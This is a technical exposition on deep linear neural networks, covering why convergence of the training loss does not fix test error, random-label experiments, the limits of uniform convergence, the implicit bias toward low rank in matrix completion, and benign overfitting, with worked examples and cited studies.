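In the earlier example with three identity layers and Φ = diag(1.2, 0.9), the limits on η are about 0.52 for the first singular value and 0.77 for the second. At η = 0.6, the second converges to 0.9, but the first ends up alternating between about 0.81 and 1.46 instead of converging to 1.2. Ghosh and colleagues analysed such oscillations in deep matrix factorisation for starts from which the singular vectors align with the target's, after which only the singular values change. In their three-layer example, the loss fell in jumps as the weights passed saddles, then oscillated periodically with the sharpness near 2/η.

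## Why reaching the lowest training loss does not fix the test error

All the convergence theorems concern the training loss, not the test error, which is the expected loss on new data from the same source. If only one end-to-end matrix reaches the lowest training loss, convergence to that loss determines the test error, but if infinitely many do, the test error can be almost anything.

### When only one matrix fits best

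When the data are whitened, which requires at least as many examples as input dimensions, the training loss has only one minimiser, the ordinary least-squares solution W = Φ. A deep linear network that converges to it therefore has the same test error as least squares, whatever the network's depth, width or starting weights. If training stops early with an excess loss of ε, W lies within √(2ε) of Φ, and their predictions differ by at most that much on any input of length 1.

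In this case, a convergence theorem and the classical theory of least squares together fully describe the trained network. Bartlett, Helmbold and Long need only the convergence theorem, because the loss they minimise is the test error.

With a finite sample, converging to the lowest training loss still does not guarantee a low test error. Suppose the labels come from a linear map of d = 100 Gaussian inputs, plus noise of variance 1. With m examples, least squares has an average squared training error of 1 − d/m and a test error of 1 + d/(m − d − 1).

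| Examples | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.09 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

No predictor can have a test error below 1 here. Gradient descent reaches the global minimum of the training loss in every row, but the smallest sample gives the lowest training error and by far the highest test error.

Test error can also be lowest before training converges. When a single layer starts at zero and trains on whitened data, its weights are aΦ, with a rising from 0 to 1. If noise accounts for half of ‖Φ‖_F² on average, and new inputs also have identity covariance, stopping at a = ½ halves the excess test error compared with training to convergence.

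### When infinitely many matrices fit

Suppose there are fewer independent examples than input dimensions. If W fits the data, so does W + V for every matrix V with VX = 0. For a network with 1,000 inputs, one output and 100 independent examples, these matrices form a 900-dimensional space.

The smallest example has one training input, (1, 0), with label 1, and the true map is also (1, 0). For W = (a, b) the training loss is ½(a − 1)², so every W = (1, b) has zero training loss. On a new input (x_1, x_2), the prediction is off by bx_2. If x_1 and x_2 each have mean square 1, the mean squared test error is b². With b = 10 the test error is 100, whereas always predicting zero has an error of 1.

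The training procedure has to settle b, because the data do not. For a single layer the gradient is (a − 1, 0), so b keeps its starting value. In a deeper network b can change during training, but the starting weights still decide where it ends. Take two layers, with the last layer at zero and

W_1 = [1 β; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. For β = 0 this is the zero-asymmetric start. The second column of W_1 multiplies only x_2, which is zero in the training data. Those weights therefore have no gradient and no influence on how the other weights train.

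For every β, the network starts as the zero map and its training loss follows the same curve, which stays below ½e^{−2t} under gradient flow. The last layer ends at about (0.79, 0), so b ends at about 0.79β and the test error at about 0.62β², which is 0 for β = 0 and about 62 for β = 10. So even the full training loss curve does not determine the test error.

The Gaussian starting weights in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* can also leave a large test error. They preserve the squared length of every input on average, so before training the network's output has mean square 1 for any input of length 1. In a very wide network, training barely changes the output along directions perpendicular to the training examples. With 100 inputs of variance 1 and 50 independent examples, the other 50 directions add about 50 to the test error, even though the training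 loss converges at the guaranteed linear rate. If the true map has one output and length 1, always predicting zero gives a test error of 1.

The lecture slides *Optimization and Generalization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen, 2019) contrast classical machine learning with deep learning. In the classical case, the objective is convex with a single global minimum, and the choice of algorithm affects only the speed of convergence. In deep learning, some global minima generalise well and others do not. In the examples above, uniqueness matters rather than convexity. The single-layer loss ½(a − 1)² is convex but has infinitely many minimisers, while the loss of a deep linear network on whitened data is non-convex but is minimised by only one end-to-end matrix.

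If most weight settings that fit the data also predicted well, the choice among them would matter little. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility with a method called guess and check, which draws random weights repeatedly until one draw fits the training data. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. The paper computes error only along the directions that the measurements do not determine. In the two-input example, this error is exactly b².

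Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check, which draws random weights until some fit the training data, gets worse as a linear network gets wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. In a wide network, therefore, fitting the training data does not by itself improve predictions along the directions that the data leave undetermined, and any success of gradient descent there must come from how it chooses among the fits. By contrast, the predictions of guess and check become perfect as depth grows, if the weights are Gaussian and rescaled so that the end-to-end matrix has norm 1. Earlier experiments on non-linear networks gave conflicting results on whether guess and check can match gradient descent, and Alexander and colleagues suspect that the answer depends on both width and depth.

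### Labels from a coin toss

The guarantees for wide networks and for the zero-asymmetric start assume nothing about how the labels relate to the inputs, so they also hold when each label is set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. No classifier can predict new tosses, so every classifier is wrong half the time on new data. A theorem that gives the same guarantee for these labels as for learnable ones cannot, on its own, imply a low test error.

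The argument applies only when the network can fit arbitrary labels. With 100 Gaussian input features and 1,000 examples labelled by coin toss, least squares leaves 90% of the squared error, so the training loss is enough to show that there is little to learn. With only 50 such examples, a single layer whose weights start at zero fits every label exactly. Its squared error on new examples averages about 2, twice the error of always predicting zero.

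Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that the image classifiers of the time were in this second situation. They replaced every label with a random one in two standard image collections, CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million in a thousand classes. They trained Inception networks on the original labels and on the random ones, with the same step sizes and other settings. The results below are from training without explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on the weights or altered copies of the images.

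| Data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Both test accuracies for random labels are at chance level. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random ones.

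The ImageNet runs also show that the lowest training loss does not always give the best predictions. With the true labels and no regularisation, test accuracy peaked at 63.16% during training and then fell to 59.80%. The peak figure is slightly too high because it was picked using the same test images. On CIFAR-10, stopping early brought no benefit.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that whatever makes optimisation easy must differ from the true cause of generalisation. Their experiment shows only that easy optimisation is not enough for generalisation, and the two could still share causes when the labels are real. Training on random labels was also not always easy. AlexNet, an older design, fitted them without a penalty on its weights. With the penalty, it still fitted the true labels but failed to converge on the random ones, so a penalty can make the training loss informative again.

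### What the labels change

The convergence theorems for linear networks depend on the labels through the size of Φ. A larger Φ raises the required width for Gaussian initialisation, in proportion to 1 + ‖Φ‖₂², and lowers the permitted step size for balanced and zero-asymmetric initialisation.

Coin-toss labels can make Φ larger. In a problem with one output, 100 Gaussian input features and a true map of length 1, the smallest Φ that fits 50 examples has a squared length of about 0.5 with the true labels and 1.02 with coin-toss labels, so the required width rises by only a third. With 95 examples, the squared lengths are 0.95 and 24, and the required width rises about thirteenfold.

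So ‖Φ‖ carries some information about whether the labels are learnable, but it cannot serve as a test, because measuring the outputs in millimetres instead of metres multiplies ‖Φ‖ by 1,000 without changing how learnable the problem is. Meeting a condition on the width also gives no bound on the test error.

Real and random labels also differ in how fast gradient descent fits them, but the guaranteed rate does not show this. For a single layer under gradient flow, the part of the error along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^{−λt}. Suppose there are two examples, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. The loss falls by a factor of a million in about 7 units of time if the labels lie along the first eigenvector, but takes about 660 if they are split evenly between the two. The theorem guarantees only the slower rate in both cases, because it has to hold for any labels.

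Real labels, unlike random ones, often depend mostly on directions in which the inputs vary a lot. The actual speed of training may therefore be a clue to the test error, even though the guaranteed speed is not. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) similarly suggests that deep networks are most likely to generalise when optimisation is fast.

 

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, likewise observe that gradient descent's preference for fits that generalise seems to appear only with certain kinds of data, not with random data. A theorem that explains generalisation must therefore include an assumption about the data, which a theorem for arbitrary labels omits by design.

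### Bounding the gap between training and test error

One could combine a convergence guarantee with a separate theorem that bounds the gap between training and test error. The usual tool is uniform convergence, which is unrelated to the convergence of training. A uniform convergence bound limits the gap for every predictor in some class at once, with high probability over the choice of training examples. If gradient descent finds a predictor in the class with zero training error, its test error is at most the bound.

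The random-label experiments rule out a useful generalisation bound for the class of all maps that a large network can compute, because that class contains a perfect fit to any labels. A natural fix is to restrict the class to the predictors that gradient descent finds on real data.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved that even this repair can fail. Their first example is a single linear layer. Each input has a short signal part, which points one way for the label +1 and the opposite way for −1, and a long noise part with D random entries. The classifier's weights start at zero and take one gradient step per example, so they end up as the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label.

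The classifier predicts the sign of its output, so it is correct when the output times the true label is positive. On a new example, the signal contributes 4 to this product, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(m/D). If D = 1,024m, this standard deviation is 1, and the classifier is wrong on about 3 in 100,000 new examples. On a training example, the noise contributes about 32 because the weights contain a copy of it, which brings the total to about 36.

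Suppose we reverse the noise part of every training example and keep the signal and the label. The product becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets the whole reversed set wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed set is as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude some unlikely training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Excluding one set from every such pair would exclude half of the total probability, so at least one pair remains. Some classifier therefore has almost no test error but an error of 100% on one of the permitted sets. The bound cannot be much below 1, even though every classifier in the class predicts almost perfectly.

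In experiments on handwritten digits, Nagarajan and Kolter found that published generalisation bounds can grow with the number of training images, m, even as the test error falls. When they trained five-layer non-linear networks on one image at a time, the test error fell as m^{−0.43}, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^{0.68}. The bounds scaled better with m when the batches were larger.

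Nagarajan and Kolter's impossibility result covers two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between training and test error in both directions. It leaves open whether uniform convergence works for training with an explicit penalty. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) reply in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* that uniform convergence can be applied to a surrogate, a simpler predictor related to the trained one, if the difference between their errors is then bounded. In the linear example, deleting the noise part of the weights gives such a surrogate. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this deletion and objected that a bound for the modified classifier does not fully explain the original. The surrogate method answers much of that objection because it also bounds the original classifier's error. But choosing a suitable surrogate requires detailed knowledge of what gradient descent has learned,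 which a result about the training loss does not provide.

### Whether optimisation is a sufficient language

In a 2019 talk, *Is Optimization a sufficient language to understand Deep Learning?*, Arora argued that the mathematics of deep learning has to go beyond the value of a single cost function, because that value does not capture important things that happen along the path of gradient descent. Different algorithms follow different paths and can end at minima with different test errors, so the algorithm that reaches the lowest value fastest, which is the conventional aim, is not always the best one. One of his three examples was matrix completion, where deep linear networks fill in the missing entries of a matrix and gradient descent tends to find fits of low rank.

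The two-layer example with β supports the argument because the loss is the same at every moment and only the weights differ. But the example also shows why convergence theory remains useful. The value 0.79 in b = 0.79β comes from the conservation law for the layers, which also proves convergence from the zero-asymmetric start. Although the theorem is only about the loss, its proof contains enough information about the weights to find the test error as well.

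Convergence theory was also meant to explain why gradient descent on a non-convex loss does not get stuck. A small gap between training and test error does not show that training succeeded. Shamir's deep linear networks with one weight per layer output almost zero for exponentially many steps, so their training and test errors are nearly equal, and both are high. A full account of a trained network has to explain both why training succeeds and why the network works on new data.

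Recent writers treat optimisation and generalisation as separate but related questions. Cohen and Razin list expressiveness, optimisation and generalisation as three separate problems, but use the same equations of motion for the last two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes them as partly overlapping programmes of explanation.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, go further towards Arora's position. They think it is still unclear how training selects a good function from the enormous number a network can represent, and expect the answer to come from close study of the training process and of natural data. One of their open problems is whether deep networks minimise some measure of complexity among the functions with low loss, an idea that researchers have made precise only in very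 specific settings. They also favour accurate predictions of typical behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. They treat deep linear networks mainly as a model whose training path one can sometimes solve exactly, and much less as a source of convergence guarantees.

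## Matrix completion: how depth and small starting weights favour low rank

When many end-to-end matrices fit the data, gradient descent from small starting weights tends to converge to one of low rank, and extra layers strengthen this tendency. Researchers study it mainly through matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix's missing entries from the known ones. For example, the matrix might be a table of film ratings where each user has rated only a few films.

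A deep linear network can be trained on this problem by using its end-to-end matrix W as the guess at the full matrix. The training loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the observed entries, and the test error is the average error on the unobserved entries. The hidden layers are wide enough for W to have any rank, so infinitely many matrices have zero training loss, including ones with arbitrary values in the unobserved entries.

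The true matrix can be recovered only if it has some structure, and the usual assumption is low rank. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 has 10,000 entries but only 975 degrees of freedom. Finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits the observed entries is computationally intractable in general, so the standard method instead minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. That problem is convex, and its solution is exactly the true matrix if there are enough observed entries and the matrix meets certain technical conditions.

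### The nuclear-norm conjecture

In 2017, Gunasekar and co-authors found that gradient descent on a two-layer network, with small steps and small starting weights, also tends to recover low-rank matrices, although nothing in the loss or the network limits the rank. They conjectured that it converges to the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. If so, the implicit regularisation would have the same effect as the familiar method of explicitly minimising the nuclear norm.

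They proved a special case in matrix sensing, a more general task in which each observation is a weighted sum of the entries. The proof requires the matrices of these weights to be symmetric and to commute, and the layers to start at a vanishingly small multiple of the identity. It also assumes that training reaches zero loss.

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora and colleagues extended this proof to every depth. This made them doubt the conjecture, because it gave the same answer at every depth, while depth clearly mattered in their experiments. Deeper networks might instead minimise a Schatten quasi-norm, the sum of σ_r^p over the singular values for some p below 1, which is closer to the rank than the nuclear norm is. They ruled this out with an example in which the observations depend only on the diagonal of W, and training ends at diag(1, 1, 0, …, 0). Changing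 the two off-diagonal zeros in the top-left 2 × 2 block to a small number ε keeps the fit exact and changes the non-zero eigenvalues to 1 + ε and 1 − ε. The nuclear norm stays the same, but every such quasi-norm falls.

At ε = 1 this matrix has rank one, so gradient flow also fails to find the lowest-rank fit. If training starts from a multiple of the identity and the observed entries are all on the diagonal, W stays diagonal throughout.

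### How fast each singular value moves

The preference for low rank comes from the preconditioner that balanced layers create under gradient flow. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, which contains the errors on the observed entries and zeros elsewhere. Let σ_r be a singular value of W, with output direction u_r and input direction v_r. Both directions keep length 1, so their turning contributes nothing to the change in σ_r, and

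dσ_r/dt = u_rᵀ (dW/dt) v_r.

The preconditioner multiplies the part of G along u_rv_rᵀ by Σ_j σ_r^{2(L−j)/L} σ_r^{2(j−1)/L}. The two exponents add up to 2 − 2/L for every j, so all L terms are equal:

dσ_r/dt = L σ_r^{2−2/L} · (−u_rᵀGv_r).

The last factor is the rate at which the loss falls as σ_r grows. A single layer has only this factor, and depth multiplies it by L σ_r^{2−2/L}.

| Singular value | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
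|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With three layers, a singular value of 0.001 changes 10,000 times more slowly than a singular value of 1, if the loss is equally sensitive to both. Small singular values therefore grow very slowly, and each one grows faster as it gets larger.

This matters because training stops once the observations fit. Suppose the only observation of a 2 × 2 matrix is that w_11 + ½w_22 = 1, and W starts at s times the identity. Then W stays diagonal, and the two diagonal entries are its singular values. Throughout training, the slope of the loss along w_22 is half its slope along w_11.

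| Layers | s | Time until w_11 reaches ½ | Final w_22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 3.5 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 9.1 | 0.0060 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 99 | 0.000008 |

A single layer ends close to w_11 = 0.8 and w_22 = 0.4, the fit with the smallest Frobenius norm. With more layers or smaller starting weights, w_11 accounts for nearly all of the observed sum and W is almost of rank one. With three layers, w_22 cannot exceed 8s, even if the observed sum were a million instead of 1. Arora and colleagues derived an upper limit of this kind for a single observation and every depth above two, assuming the singular directions have stopped turning, and found that it falls as depth increases.

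The rank-one fit with w_11 = 1 also has the smallest nuclear norm, so this example does not distinguish between the two explanations. Distinguishing them requires a problem in which low rank and low nuclear norm conflict.

### Experiments on 100 × 100 matrices

Rank is a poor measure for a trained network, because its small singular values are rarely exactly zero. Arora and colleagues used the effective rank instead. They divided the singular values by their sum, computed the entropy of the resulting proportions and took the exponential. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, but if one is a hundred times the other, the effective rank is about 1.06.

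They generated random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 and trained networks of two, three and four layers on randomly chosen entries. Every hidden layer had 100 units, and the starting weights were independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 0.001. Training continued until the loss fell below 10⁻⁶ or a million steps had passed.

With many observed entries, networks of every depth recovered the true matrix, and so did nuclear-norm minimisation. With fewer, nuclear-norm minimisation failed to recover it, and the networks consistently had lower errors. Networks with three or four layers did much better than those with two. The networks' solutions had a larger nuclear norm than the minimum but a lower effective rank, so where low nuclear norm and low rank conflicted, gradient descent favoured low rank. Li, Ma and Zhang had proved a version of the conjecture in 2018, but only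 for problems with enough observations for both goals to give the same matrix, so their proof does not show which one gradient descent favours.

Dividing the standard deviation of the starting weights by 2 or 4 moved the two-layer solutions further towards low rank, but made no visible difference with three layers. Arora and colleagues suggest that two layers might match three, but only with starting weights far smaller than people normally use.

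They also trained on 10,000 MovieLens ratings from a table of 943 users and 1,682 films. Deeper networks again gave solutions of lower effective rank. Real ratings need not come from a matrix of exactly low rank, so this experiment confirms the bias towards low rank but does not show that it improves predictions.

### A 2 × 2 matrix with one hidden entry

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) found a 2×2 matrix completion problem in which moving towards low rank conflicts with minimising any norm. The observed entries are w_12 = 1, w_21 = 1 and w_22 = 0, and w_11 is hidden. Every matrix that fits these entries has determinant −1 and therefore rank 2, but the fits get closer to rank one as w_11 grows.

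| Hidden entry w_11 | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms are all smallest at w_11 = 0. For any other norm, the values of w_11 that minimise it also lie in a bounded range.

Under gradient flow from balanced layers, the determinant of W keeps its sign. Suppose it starts positive. Then w_11w_22 > w_12w_21 at all times. If the loss is ℓ, each observed entry is within √(2ℓ) of its target. Once ℓ is below ½, the product w_12w_21 is therefore at least (1 − √(2ℓ))², while w_22 is at most √(2ℓ) in size. Dividing gives

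|w_11| ≥ 1/√(2ℓ) − 2.

At a loss of 10⁻⁴, the hidden entry has magnitude at least 68, and at 10⁻⁸ at least 7,000. As the loss goes to zero, every norm of W goes to infinity, while the effective rank falls to 1. If the true hidden entry is 0, the test error also goes to infinity.

Razin and Cohen show that the determinant starts positive with probability one half under most common random initialisations, and that shrinking the starting weights doesn't change its sign. The theorem doesn't cover the other half of the starts, but it applies to exactly those if one of the two observed entries equal to 1 is changed to −1. Their proof that the loss reaches zero covers only two-layer networks where W starts as a positive multiple of the identity, with a factor of at most 1. For deeper networks they rely on experiments, in which the hidden entry grew as the loss fell, most strongly with three or more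 layers.

The argument also does not depend on the divergence. If w_22 is 0.01 instead of 0, the matrix with w_11 = 100 fits the observed entries and has rank exactly one, while the nuclear norm is smallest at w_11 = 0.01. A run that starts with a positive determinant and reaches zero loss must end with w_11 at 100 or more, because the determinant cannot become negative.

### Learning one rank at a time

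Rank minimisation does not fully describe gradient descent either, since no efficient method can find the lowest-rank fit in every problem. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) proposed a more precise account, in which gradient descent raises the rank of W step by step and stops when W fits the data. They studied symmetric two-layer networks, W = UUᵀ, under gradient flow in the limit as the starting weights shrink to zero.

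Near zero, the loss is almost linear in W, so U follows dU/dt = QU, where Q is the negative gradient of the loss at W = 0. The component of U along the top eigenvector of Q grows exponentially faster than the rest. By the time W is large enough to affect the loss, it is nearly rank one.

If all entries are observed and W starts at α times the identity, the eigenvalue of W with target μ rises sharply at a time of about ln(1/α)/(2μ). For α = 10⁻⁶ and target eigenvalues of 4, 2 and 1, these times are 1.7, 3.5 and 6.9. Between rises, W is close to the best rank-one or rank-two approximation of the target matrix. All the eigenvalues eventually rise in this case, but if some entries are hidden, W may fit all the observations at an early stage, and the remaining eigenvalues then never rise.

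Li and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called greedy low-rank learning. It starts with a single column in U and trains until the gradient vanishes. If a better fit exists, it adds a tiny new column in the direction that lowers the loss fastest and trains again. They proved that gradient flow from vanishingly small starting weights follows the first stage of this algorithm if the largest eigenvalue of Q is positive and unique. If the first stage ends at a global minimum, then under mild further conditions gradient flow ends there too.

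This gave them a direct counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture, a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix with a 1 in position (1, 3), 100 in positions (1, 4) and (2, 3), and the same numbers in the mirror-image positions. All other entries are hidden. The fit with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2 and nuclear norm 400. Gradient flow from vanishingly small starting weights instead finds a rank-one fit with nuclear norm 20,002. The hidden entry in position (2, 4) is 1 in the first fit and 10,000 in the second. Unlike in the original 2 × 2 example, training has a finite limit, as the conjecture requires.

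For stages after the first, the theorem assumes that gradient flow approaches each intermediate solution with some component in the next direction of growth. In experiments with 20 × 20 matrices of rank 3 and 30% of the entries observed, gradient descent's path got closer to the greedy algorithm's as the starting weights shrank. For three or more layers, Li and colleagues proved agreement with the greedy algorithm for identity initialisation and the early part of training. At these depths the path depends less on the starting scale, which helps explain why three layers did not need smaller starting weights in the 100 × 100 experiments.

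For a while, it was unclear whether norms could still play some role. Milanesi, Kadri and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Tensor Factorization*, called the norm explanation increasingly untrustworthy but said they could not yet reject it. They extended the experiments to tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions) and found that gradient descent again favoured low rank, where the definition of rank depended on how they factorised the tensor.

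A similar conflict appears in classification. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) studies a simplified deep classifier that often converges to a low-rank matrix of class scores, even when a known alternative matrix separates the classes by a larger margin relative to its size. With 16 classes, the average effective rank after long training fell steadily as depth increased.

### Diagonal networks, where a norm does explain the bias

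The conjecture of Gunasekar and co-authors holds when the observation matrices commute, because the eigenvectors then stay fixed throughout training and only the eigenvalues change. A diagonal linear network has this property by design, because every layer is a diagonal matrix. The network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, in which each coefficient β_i is a product of L weights. To allow coefficients of either sign, researchers usually take the difference of two such products, β_i = u_i^L − v_i^L.

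Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, restate an exact result for gradient flow on these networks. If L = 2 and every weight starts at α, then among all coefficient vectors that fit the data, training finds the one that minimises Σ q(β_i/α²), where

q(z) = 2 − √(z² + 4) + z · arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so a large α leads to the fit with the smallest sum of squares, as a single layer starting at zero would. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| ln|z|, only slightly faster than |z|. A small α therefore leads to a fit with nearly the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse, with most coefficients close to zero. In the diagonal case, sparsity corresponds to low rank, and the sum of absolute values corresponds to the nuclear norm.

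Fitting one training example with inputs 1 and ½ and label 1 requires β_1 + ½β_2 = 1. Starting weights of 1 give β_2 = 0.39, starting weights of 0.1 give 0.097, and starting weights of 0.01 give 0.010. The smallest starting weights give by far the best predictions if the true coefficients are (1, 0), but the largest give the best predictions if the true coefficients are (0.8, 0.4).

Earlier work on networks with more than two layers mostly studied gradient flow, or needed exponentially small steps to extend the result to gradient descent. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut cover gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent at every depth with realistic step sizes. They prove that the weights themselves converge, which does not follow from convergence of the loss. The limit solves the same minimisation problem as under gradient flow, except that a correction changes the starting weights in the formula.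 The correction depends on the step sizes and the whole path of training, and it vanishes as the step sizes go to zero.

### How much of the bias comes from gradient descent

The guess-and-check results of Alexander and colleagues suggest that a deep network might favour low rank even without gradient descent. In their experiments on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 observations, two-layer networks trained by gradient descent recovered the matrix well at every width. Guess and check, however, fails in very wide networks because random weights make the entries of W nearly independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting the observations well gives no information about the other entries.

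With more layers, guess and check came close to gradient descent, because a product of many random Gaussian matrices is very likely to be close to rank one. Its largest singular value outgrows the others. Most deep networks that fit the data are therefore nearly rank one before any training. The theorem on depth assumes that the true matrix also has rank one, so this built-in bias happens to match it.

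Part of the effect of depth therefore comes from the architecture. In wide networks with few layers, gradient descent causes nearly all of the preference for low rank. The singular-value law also shows that depth affects the path of training, since both singular values in the example with w_11 and w_22 start equal, with no initial preference for rank one.

### Small starts lie next to a saddle

Convergence is hardest to guarantee from the small starting weights that produce the strongest bias towards low rank. These weights lie close to the saddle at the origin, where W has no deficiency margin if the target has rank two or more. Cohen and Razin proved that this saddle is also not strict in networks with three or more layers.

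The delay near the saddle grows as the bias toward low rank gets stronger. In the example with w_11 and w_22, starting at s = 10⁻⁶ delays training by about 7 units of time with two layers, 100 with three and 7,900 with ten. Alexander and colleagues stopped their own experiments at ten layers because vanishing gradients made gradient descent too slow.

Most theorems about the bias therefore do not address convergence. Arora and colleagues say they study which solution gradient descent reaches, not whether it reaches an optimum or how fast. The convergence theorem for small, balanced starting weights in networks with one output assumes whitened data. With such data, only one W has the lowest loss, so no preference among fits is needed.

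Alexander and colleagues restate one result by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues that covers both convergence and generalisation for gradient descent with finite steps. It guarantees a low error on the unobserved part of the matrix after a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/η, where η is the step size. The network must have two layers, and the variance of its Gaussian starting weights must be below a constant times h^{−27/2}, where h is the network's width. At width 100, this limit is 10⁻²⁷ times the constant.

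The result also requires the observations to satisfy the restricted isometry property, meaning that they approximately preserve the Frobenius norm of every low-rank matrix. Random weighted sums of all the entries have this property if there are enough of them. Matrix completion never does, because a matrix whose only non-zero entry is hidden has rank one, yet all its observed entries are zero.

Starting weights with good convergence guarantees can have a much weaker bias towards low rank. In the example with w_11 and w_22, the zero-asymmetric start of Wu and colleagues for two layers sets the last layer to zero and the first to the identity. The loss then falls without delay, at least as fast as e^{−2.5t}, the rate for a single layer. But w_22 ends at 0.34, not far from the single layer's 0.40. The balanced start at s = 10⁻⁶ makes little progress for about 7 units of time, but ends with w_22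 at 0.001.

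## Risk bounds for deep linear networks that fit noisy data exactly

In regression, unlike in matrix completion, every training example gives a complete input and output. One line of work on benign overfitting in regression covers convergence and test error together. Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data almost as well as possible.

### The minimum-norm interpolant

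With fewer independent examples than inputs, infinitely many matrices satisfy WX = Y. The minimum-norm interpolant is the one with the smallest Frobenius norm,

W_min = Y(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The rows of the minimum-norm exact fit are linear combinations of the training inputs, and no other exact fit has this property. If V is the difference between two exact fits, then VX = 0, so every row of V is perpendicular to all the training inputs. If both fits have the property, the rows of V are also linear combinations of those inputs, so V must be zero.

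A single layer that starts at zero converges to W_min, because gradient descent with the gradient (WX − Y)Xᵀ only adds combinations of the training inputs to the rows of W. Gruber and Avron (2024), in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias*, also show that a layer with other starting weights keeps the part of them that is perpendicular to the training inputs, while the rest becomes W_min.

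### When fitting the noise does little harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, determined when W_min predicts nearly as well as the best linear map, even though it has fitted the noise in m training labels. They assume a single output, noise of variance at least σ² with light tails, and inputs that are a linear transformation of independent components with light tails. The answer depends on the eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … of the input covariance, which are the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions. Leaving out the j largest, they define two effective ranks for the rest:

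r_j = Σ_{i>j} λ_i / λ_{j+1} and R_j = (Σ_{i>j} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>j} λ_i².

Both ranks equal the number of remaining directions if those directions all have the same variance, and are smaller if a few dominate.

Let j* be the smallest j for which r_j is at least a certain constant times m. If j* is more than a constant fraction of m, fitting the noise adds at least a constant multiple of σ² to the expected test error. Otherwise it adds, up to constant factors,

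σ² (j*/m + m/R_{j*}).

The first term is the usual error from estimating j* weights from m examples. The second is the error from storing the remaining noise in the weak directions, those after the first j*. When there are enough weak directions, their contribution to XᵀX is close to s times the identity, where s is the sum of their variances. In the strong directions, W_min therefore behaves like ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights, with penalty strength s. The weights in the weak directions fit the error that ridge regression leaves on the training examples. A new input barely overlaps with the training inputs in these directions, so the stored noise hardly affects its prediction.

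The learned map must also retain the true map, which requires r_0 to be small compared with m. The table shows how the two requirements conflict when all directions have equal variance. It assumes 1,000 Gaussian examples and a true map W*. In the last row, W* depends only on the five strong directions.

| Input directions | Excess error from noise | Excess error from missing signal |
|---|---|---|
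| 2,000 of variance 1 | σ² | 0.5‖W*‖² |
| 1 million of variance 1 | 0.001σ² | 0.999‖W*‖² |
| 5 of variance 1 and 1 million of variance 10⁻⁶ | 0.006σ² | 10⁻⁶‖W*‖² |

When the directions have equal variances, adding more of them reduces both the noise and the signal in W_min's predictions, until W_min predicts almost zero everywhere. In the last row, W_min fits all 1,000 noisy labels exactly, and this raises its risk by only 0.6% of the noise variance.

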